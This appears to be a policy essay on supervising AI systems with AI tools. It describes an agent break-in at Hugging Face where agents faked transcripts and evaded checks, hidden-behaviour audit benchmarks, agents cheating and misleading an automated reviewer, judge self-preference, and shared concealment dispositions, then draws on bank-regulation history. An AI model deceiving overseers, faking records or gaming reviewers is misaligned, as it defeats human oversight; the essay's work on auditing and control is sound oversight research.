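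A model then sorts the material. It might label every message that mentions a failure of the monitor and rate its importance from 1 to 5. People write the instructions, and small differences in wording can matter. A model told to look for failures might pass over an engineer's remark that the alerts had been oddly quiet that week. In a second essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu writes that some leading institutions run an alternative model in parallel and compare the answers. Examiners could do the same and read the messages on which the two models disagree.

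Next, an investigator agent probes the system itself. This agent is an AI model that has tools to question another model, run its code and try out attacks. Here it would try to switch off the monitor or get dangerous behaviour past it undetected. People decide what the agent may access and when its testing has been thorough enough.

The agent then drafts its findings. If it reports that three commands disable the monitor, an examiner can run them to check. A finding that engineers knew about the fault and ignored it requires someone to read the surrounding messages, because the supervisor may have to defend that finding in court.

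Finally, people check a sample of the agent's findings. This shows how often the agent raises false alarms, but not how much it missed. To estimate that, examiners also need to read some of the records that the model sorted as harmless. Suppose there are 70,000 of these, and an examiner reads 100 at random and finds nothing wrong. The examiner can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of them are troubling, but that could still mean almost 2,100 records. If only one record shows the monitor's failure, the chance that it is in the sample is 1 in 700.

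Human review becomes a formality when an examiner has to confirm 200 findings in an afternoon. Most people would read the model's summaries instead of the records and approve whatever sounded plausible. A supervisor could detect this by adding false findings to the model's findings and counting how many its examiners reject. It could also plant a few known faults in the records to see how many the model finds.

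### How investigators read the Hugging Face records

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods in unusual detail. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had turned part of a software store into a message board. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) says the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels.

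OpenAI's own AI models did most of the reading. The investigators relied mainly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents, and they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the agents involved in the break-in, and an internal research model accounted for nearly all the rest.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up what they found. One of these sweeps produced the estimate that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The investigators read many of the messages themselves. They also read passages of transcripts,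 usually ones the investigating agents had picked out.

The investigators' most successful check was simple. On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They had an agent take 100 random messages from the board and look for the transcript of whoever wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent. AI helped to expose this gap in the information because people had given it a narrow question whose answer OpenAI could verify.

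The agents did worse when they had to recognise deception. Some of the attackers had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. An early sweep for deception found no cases of this. A later one found it in 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators knew of, including one by the agent that started the message board. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they could not rule out subtler ones.

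GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The analysis agent failed to make clear that this was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from the message board used by the other attackers. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

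Human review was thin in places. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, from which the investigators wrote their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 91 pages. Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators had no time to read much of the final analysis. One of the three looked for agents evading security checks, and a supervisor would probably have wanted to read about that sweep first.

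Albergotti concludes that using AI to monitor AI falls short today. That fairly describes this case, but METR also says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI. It thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. A supervisor with permanent staff and a legal right to the records could spend months instead of six days checking the agents' findings, though it would still need the agents to decide where to look.

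### How often AI auditors find a known fault

After a real incident, nobody can say how much the AI readers missed. Researchers can measure this only on systems whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of an open model to misbehave. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

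The auditor was an investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses correct. They ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
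|---|---|
| A helper model that writes passages for the examined model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that prompts the examined model to write a user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the examined model's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A method of shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

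Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it had Petri's summaries, it asked the models far fewer questions. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries. When the agent shifted a model's activations towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, which led the agent to investigate false leads. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped in some cases, but they never did as well overall as the helper models. A supervisor with limited influence might therefore do better to press for unlimited questioning of a model than for access to its activations.

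Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. In the group that was easiest to audit, where models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the agent found 51.3 per cent of the behaviours, averaged across tools. In the hardest group, where models had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model with a fault that its developer did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves. But a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is now well behind the best models, might find more.

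People have had mixed results in similar exercises. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But Taylor and colleagues found that auditors who could question models but not examine their internals could not identify which ones were sandbagging.

*AuditBench* did not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. It also cannot show how often the agent would accuse a sound model, because every model in it had a planted fault. This is a serious omission for a supervisor. Suppose that 5 in 100 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that an auditor detects 58 per cent of these and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the others. Fewer than one in four of its accusations would be correct. If it wrongly accused only 1 per cent of the others, about three in four would be correct. The Hugging Face investigation suggests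 that false alarms are a real problem. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another searched freely for anything interesting, and many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

### Repairing faults that people can already measure

AI agents have done better at correcting known faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and tested each proposal for about half an hour on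 a single chip.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one, so raising a result from 60 to 80 per cent would close half the gap. They combined three to five tests and gave a method no credit unless it improved the model's results on all of them. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's result on another test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

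For seven of the ten problems, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

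In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on a Petri audit of the same ten problems to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. The result is weak evidence about other faults, because the audit covered only the behaviours that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

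A monitoring system, also running Claude Opus 4.8, caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The true rate of cheating is unknown because the monitor may have missed some cases.

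The main limit for a supervisor is that the agents need a test to improve on, so they can't repair a fault that nobody has thought to measure. Someone still has to find the fault first, and the auditing agents were much less reliable at that. But once examiners have described a fault well enough to test for it, they could reasonably ask a developer for a first attempt at a fix within days.

Examiners should not give the developer all their tests, however. When the agents trained a model against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A developer that knew exactly how examiners would try to switch off its monitor could block those attempts and leave the monitor vulnerable to other attacks. The examiners would need to keep some attacks secret and try them on the repaired monitor.

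## When the examiner's tool comes from the examined firm

Circularity means that an examination depends on tools, data or judgements supplied by the firm being examined. For example, examiners can't keep their attacks secret from a developer if they carry them out with the developer's model, running on its servers. Supervisors may end up in this position because the firms they examine make the best tools. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in came close to it, since they read OpenAI's records mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered some of the attacking agents.

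### The circularity argument

The case against letting a firm's model examine the firm's systems has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An examination gives a supervisor reason to trust a system only as far as the supervisor has reason to trust the tool that did the examining.
2. Examiners cannot check the tool's most important verdicts themselves, which is why they need the tool.
3. Their reason to trust the tool therefore has to come from the firm that made it, through its tests, its records or its word.
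4. Whether the firm's tests, records and word deserve trust is part of what the examination is meant to find out.
5. The examination therefore assumes part of what it is meant to establish.

Premise 2 is false when the tool reports a fault that examiners can reproduce, because it then doesn't matter who built the tool. The argument therefore mainly gives examiners reason to doubt the tool when it reports no faults.

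Premise 3 is false when the supervisor can test the tool on cases whose answers it already knows. Someone who buys a thermometer from a dubious seller can put it in boiling water and see whether it reads 100 degrees. The buyer then has some evidence that didn't come from the seller, though it doesn't prove the thermometer is accurate at 40 degrees.

### Control over access and versions

A firm that supplies the tool usually supplies the records as well. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

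METR had much more information for the next report, because Anthropic shared a private version and a lot of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Good access evidently lets an outsider disagree with a firm on specific points.

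But METR depended on Anthropic for the data, which the company provided over about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have even less information, because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up.

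The firm can also change the tool. Customers usually reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the developer can alter the model, its standing instructions or its filters, so a supervisor that tested the tool in March may be using something different in June. Even specialists can see little of what happens on those servers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a study of how models pick up traits from one another, focuses on open models because OpenAI gives no details of how its service fine-tunes models (trains them further for customers).

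### When the firm can rehearse

Suppose the AI-written monitor has 100 faults and the examiners' tool can find 80 of them. The developer built the tool, so it runs the tool on the monitor before the examination and repairs all 80. The examiners then run the same tool and find nothing. The developer has done nothing wrong, and its monitor is much better than before. But 20 faults remain, and the examiners would have got the same result if there were none. Examiners who knew only that the tool catches 80 per cent of faults would probably conclude that few remained.

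A less honest developer could exploit the tool's biases. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models choose the better of two news summaries, each labeled with its source. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that now carried their own name. This happened with one of two collections of articles, while the other showed no clear effect. A developer that knew of such a weakness could easily add wording to its files that triggers it.

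### Self-preference

The same researchers also tested whether models favour their own work even without labels. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of the two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the models' choices often depended on which summary came first.

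All three models favoured their own summaries more than the quality justified. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own writing, both exceeded 90 per cent. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues ruled out some other explanations and suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they accept that the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

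All of these models are now obsolete, and summarising the news has little in common with reviewing security software, so the numbers are weak evidence about current models. But they give a supervisor a reason to check for the same bias before letting a model review code it wrote.

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models as

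κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is how often the two give the same answer and *e* is how often they would do so if they were equally accurate but independent. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, but only 67 per cent of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model got 51 per cent right on a multiple-choice version of the questions, against 41 per cent for the small Qwen model. Part of the correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, which is still large enough to change which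 of two systems an examiner would consider safer.

### Anthropic's models rate their own share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. The company rated 26 per cent of the work in August as AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

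Anthropic discloses that its own models made the ratings. It also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model biased towards its own work might overstate Claude's contribution. A constant bias couldn't explain most of the rise since February, but a change in the rating model between the two dates might. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic supports the general direction but doesn't confirm the 26 per cent figure.

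A supervisor could check the model's ratings independently with little effort, because people can read a project's records and judge whether a person or Claude led the work. If its staff rated 400 randomly chosen pieces of work and also put 26 per cent at AL4, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. The staff would need the complete list of projects to draw from, and they shouldn't see the model's ratings before making their own.

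In a harder case from the same post, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to human reviewers. Reviewers who see only those cases can't tell what the system wrongly ranks as unimportant.

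To find such mistakes, people would have to sample both the remaining flagged transcripts and the much larger set that the system never flagged. Random checks work well for estimating something common, such as who led a project, but finding rare and serious faults would require a very large sample.

### Mistakes that two reviewers share

A supervisor might add a second tool to catch what the first one misses. Whether this works depends on whether the tools' errors are correlated, meaning that both make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

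Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, the share missed by both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share missed by both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.6, that is 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6 per cent. The second reviewer then catches 32 per cent of the faults the first missed, compared with 80 per cent if their misses were independent.

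When the reviewers miss different shares, *p* and *q*, the formula becomes *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). The table gives results for a first reviewer who misses 20 per cent.

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Equally good, similar | 20% | 0.6 | 13.6% |
| Weaker, nearly independent | 40% | 0.1 | 10.0% |
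| Much weaker, nearly independent | 60% | 0.1 | 14.0% |

A second reviewer that misses twice as many faults as an excellent one can therefore be more useful, if the excellent one closely resembles the first reviewer. Even one that misses 60 per cent of faults is nearly as useful as the excellent one.

Correlation can also mislead examiners about how many faults remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Examiners could use the same method by comparing two reviewers' lists of faults. If there are 1,000 faults and each reviewer independently finds 800, then 640 will appear on both lists, and 800 × 800 / 640 correctly gives a total of 1,000. Together the reviewers have found 960, so examiners would know that about 40 remain.

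With a correlation of 0.6, the lists share 736 faults, and the same calculation estimates a total of about 870. The reviewers have found 864 between them, so examiners would think that about six remained, when there are 136. The examiners would probably take the large overlap as a sign of thorough work.

There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 per cent against about 13 per cent.

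Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas the 0.6 in the example concerns how often two reviewers miss the same fault. A supervisor would have to measure how often its own tools miss the same faults. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it shouldn't assume the tools' errors are independent, and that the problem grows as models improve, since more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure.

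Adding many more models doesn't necessarily help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a comparison in which all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

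At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. This is little help in a legal quiz, because nobody knows which model is right. Examiners are better off when their tools disagree about a fault they can reproduce. They should look into any fault that even one tool reports, rather than take a vote, and accept that they will spend some of their time on false alarms.

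Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it could not credit right answers to questions it would have got wrong. A supervisor with an outdated tool might therefore see a new system's good work reported as faulty.

### Dispositions that two models share

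A tool can miss a fault because of a blind spot, but it could also detect the fault and omit it from its report because its training gave it a tendency to protect similar systems or to avoid trouble for its developer. If the examined system had the same tendency, neither would report the other.

Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest one way models might come to share a disposition without anyone noticing. In one, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and even included cat puns in its answers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in several OpenAI models and an open Qwen model, and other researchers found it in one of Google's open models.

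The effect passed between models that started from the same trained model. A developer may well build its examining tool and its other systems from one such model, and train some of them on text that others of them wrote. A person who inspected that text for signs of a bad disposition might find only numbers.

It is unclear how far the result extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may be much less of a concern when a developer trains the full model. The experiments also do not show that a tendency to hide security faults, which is very different from a fondness for cats, would pass between models in the same way. But models from one company may share a disposition simply because the company rewarded the same behaviour in all of them.

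### Finding a tool the firm doesn't control

**A rival developer's model** would stop the examined firm from changing the tool or seeing how examiners used it. It would also be less likely to share the dispositions of the firm's model, since it would have a different base, but it would probably still share many of its blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and about 7 on the larger one. Most of the agreement therefore also occurs between models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the start-up Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. A supervisor should measure how alike two tools are before relying on their having different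 makers.

Using a rival's model to examine a developer also creates problems. No developer would want its training records on a competitor's servers, so the rival would have to let the supervisor run the model on separate computers. The rival might also gain from a delay to the developer's release. This conflict of interest would matter less for the problems its model reported, because examiners could try to reproduce them. But two companies whose models regularly examined each other might both prefer lenient tools.

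**Open-weight models**, which anyone can download, are easier to run in private. A supervisor could keep one on its own machines, where no developer could alter it or read the records. But the best open models are weaker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the lead of the top closed model over the top open one at 3.3 per cent in March 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024. That figure describes general performance, and an open model could be much further behind at finding a subtle flaw in code that a frontier model wrote. It may still be worth using as a second reviewer if its mistakes differ enough from those of the firm's tool.

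However, the developer can download the same open model and rehearse with it. The supervisor would need to keep secret the instructions and any extra training it gives the model.

One compromise is for the developer to give the supervisor, or a custodian both sides trust, a frozen copy of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the tool behaves. The supervisor could then test the tool once and know that the results still applied to the version it was using. It would have to replace the copy as newer systems appeared and guard it well, because the weights of a frontier model are worth stealing. The copy would also keep every blind spot and disposition the model had when it was copied.

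### Planting faults to test the tool

A supervisor can estimate how often its tool misses faults by planting some itself. None of the arrangements above provides that estimate. Examiners might insert 50 faults into a copy of the monitor's code, run the tool and count how many it finds. If it finds 40, its detection rate on such faults is about 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. This evidence comes from the supervisor's own test, so it counters premise 3 of the circularity argument.

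The same test can measure how correlated two tools' errors are. If the tools were independent and each missed 20 per cent of the 50 faults, about two faults would escape both. If seven escaped both, examiners would know that the second tool was adding much less than it seemed to. Similarly, Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to correct AI judges' scores for each pair of judge and examined model.

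People can plant only faults they can think of, which may leave out the ones that matter most. A rival's model could write subtler faults. The test could then include some that examiners couldn't find themselves, as long as they could trigger each one and watch the monitor fail. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues suspect of the behaviours they planted in *AuditBench*, so the measured rate is probably too high.

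The developer and the tool must both be unable to identify which faults the examiners planted. A tool that detected the test might report every planted fault but omit a real one. Examiners should therefore mix the faults into ordinary work and run the test on their own computers, so that the developer can't see what they have changed.

### When an all-clear is worth having

If examiners initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitor has a serious flaw, and the firm's tool finds nothing, that chance falls to about 17 per cent, assuming the tool misses 20 per cent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A second all-clear from an equally good tool would lower it to about 4 per cent if the tools were independent, but only to about 12 per cent if they were similar and their misses had a correlation of 0.6.

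The supervisor avoids the circularity if it measures the 20 per cent and the correlation itself, using faults like the one it is worried about and a version of the tool that the firm can't change. If it takes those numbers from the developer, the all-clear is no more reliable than the developer's own assurance, which the supervisor could have asked for without an examination.

Bank supervisors have long depended on banks' own risk models in a similar way, and frontier developers could also supply useful tools. A supervisor can safely use a firm's model to search for faults and to sort records for people to read, but shouldn't accept the model's all-clear as sufficient for a release unless it has tested the model in the way just described.

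Even that test could miss a shared disposition to conceal if the tool can tell planted faults from real ones. The most practical protection is a second reviewer built on a different base model by a different developer, because a fault would then go unreported only if both reviewers left it out, for different reasons. If no such reviewer is good enough to find the flaw, examiners can't check the first tool's all-clear or establish that the tool is honest. They would then do better to restrict what the developer may use the monitor for.

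## What happened when bank supervisors relied on banks' own models

Since the 1990s, bank supervisors have let banks calculate how much capital they must hold using risk models that the banks design and the supervisors approve. Many of the largest banks do this. Economists have compared many of these models' predictions with what happened.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Banks usually want to hold less of it than would be best for the public, partly because they expect governments to rescue them in a crisis. A low risk estimate from a bank's own model saves the bank money by reducing the capital it must hold.

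### From fixed weights to banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main economies, agreed its first capital standard in 1988. It sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100 per cent. Corporate loans were weighted at 100 per cent, so a bank that lent a company €100 million needed €8 million of capital, whether the company was sound or close to bankruptcy. Supervisors could check this sum with little expertise. But risky companies paid more interest than safe ones, so banks had a reason to prefer lending to the risky ones.

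Banks were first allowed to use their own models for trading. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks needed against changes in market prices. The industry asked to use its own models instead, and the Committee agreed, as long as banks met standards for managing risk. The next version of the rules, Basel II, extended this approach to loans and took effect for German banks in 2007. A bank could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight.

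Banks know their borrowers much better than officials do, so supervisors could hardly have built better models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. German supervisors asked each bank to show that it had used a model in its own business for at least three years and that the model suited its purpose. That was a sensible condition, since a bank that misjudges its borrowers loses money. Supervisors didn't have the staff to examine all the models at once, so they generally took them in the order in which banks applied. Banks then had to validate approved models every year.

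### Judging a model by its results

Supervisors could check a bank's trading model without understanding it, by comparing its predictions with results in what is called a backtest. Each day the model estimated the bank's value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. If the bank lost more than that the next day, supervisors counted a breach.

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), supervisors were to count the breaches over the latest 250 trading days. The bank's capital requirement was its own estimate of value at risk over ten days, multiplied by at least 3. Up to four breaches put the bank in a green zone, where the multiplier stayed at 3. In the yellow zone, the multiplier rose from 3.4 for five breaches to 3.85 for nine, unless the bank could show that its model was sound. Ten or more breaches put the bank in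 the red zone, where the multiplier was 4 and supervisors were to accept almost no excuses.

If the chance of a breach is *p* each day and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *n* breaches in 250 days is

P(*n*) = [250! / (*n*! (250 − *n*)!)] × *p*^*n* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *n*).

A correct model has *p* = 0.01 and should produce 2.5 breaches a year on average. The table shows how often correct and faulty models would land in each zone.

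| True chance of a breach each day | Expected breaches | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If a bank's losses exceed its model's value-at-risk estimate twice as often as they should, the bank has a 44 per cent chance of looking fine to supervisors and a 3 per cent chance of facing their strictest response. If its trading results follow a normal distribution, the bank is understating its value at risk by about 12 per cent.

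A bank that understated risk by that much would benefit even if supervisors applied every penalty. Its multiplier would average about 3.3, compared with 3.05 for a bank with a correct model, which would also incur some penalties in unlucky years. But the multiplier would apply to a figure that was 12 per cent too low, so on average the bank would still hold about 4 per cent less capital than it should. It would also get the saving immediately, before any penalty.

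The Committee knew that the test was weak. No cut-off would catch most of the bad models without also flagging many good ones, but the Committee preferred an imperfect rule to leaving everything to judgement. It also warned that fees included in the trading results could hide a faulty model, and urged banks to test their models against the results they would have had if their positions had stayed unchanged overnight.

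The assumption that days are independent is harder to fix. When markets change suddenly, losses may exceed a model's estimate ten times in a few weeks for a single reason, and most other banks' models may fail at the same time. The Committee let supervisors be lenient in such cases, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

Supervisors still use the test. In 2025, JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more in capital against trading risk after a turbulent quarter in which American banks had their most breaches since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

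### What banks did with their discretion

The change to Basel II gave Behn and colleagues an unusually good way to study banks' estimates. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans over in stages. A company might therefore have one loan whose capital requirement depended on the lender's model and another, from a different bank, whose requirement still used a fixed risk weight. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first could lower its capital requirement by giving a low estimate.

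For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The estimates that affected capital were also lower than the default rates that followed. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. Supervisors had approved the best-performing models first, so the estimates that affected capital should have been more accurate than the others.

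The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, and their interest rates predicted defaults better than their official estimates did. Banks were required to use the models in their own business, but evidently this did not make them rely on the results when pricing loans.

Behn and colleagues don't allege fraud, and none of this requires it. Banks did not significantly lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. A model that had worked well on past loans worked less well once the bank could save capital by lending to companies whose risk the model underestimated. Supervisors who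 approved a model based on its past performance would have had little warning of this.

In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates of the chance of default on 14,870 large loans, each shared by several banks, between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate for the same loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median and another's were 69 per cent above it.

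Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default were about 0.07 points lower, a tenth of the median estimate. This pattern was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about whom outsiders know more. However, the comparison can't show which bank was right, and banks may disagree honestly. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found wide disagreement among nine large American banks, but only a few set their estimates of default systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) found that differences in credit models, private information and incentives all help explain the gaps. The German study is stronger evidence of understatement because it compared the estimates with actual defaults.

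Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected backtest results for trading models from 497 quarterly reports by large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. A correct model should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54, so over the full period their models looked excellent. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, or roughly one breach every three years, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A supervisor who checked the record at the end of 2006 would have had no reason to worry about these models, though they began to fail soon afterwards.

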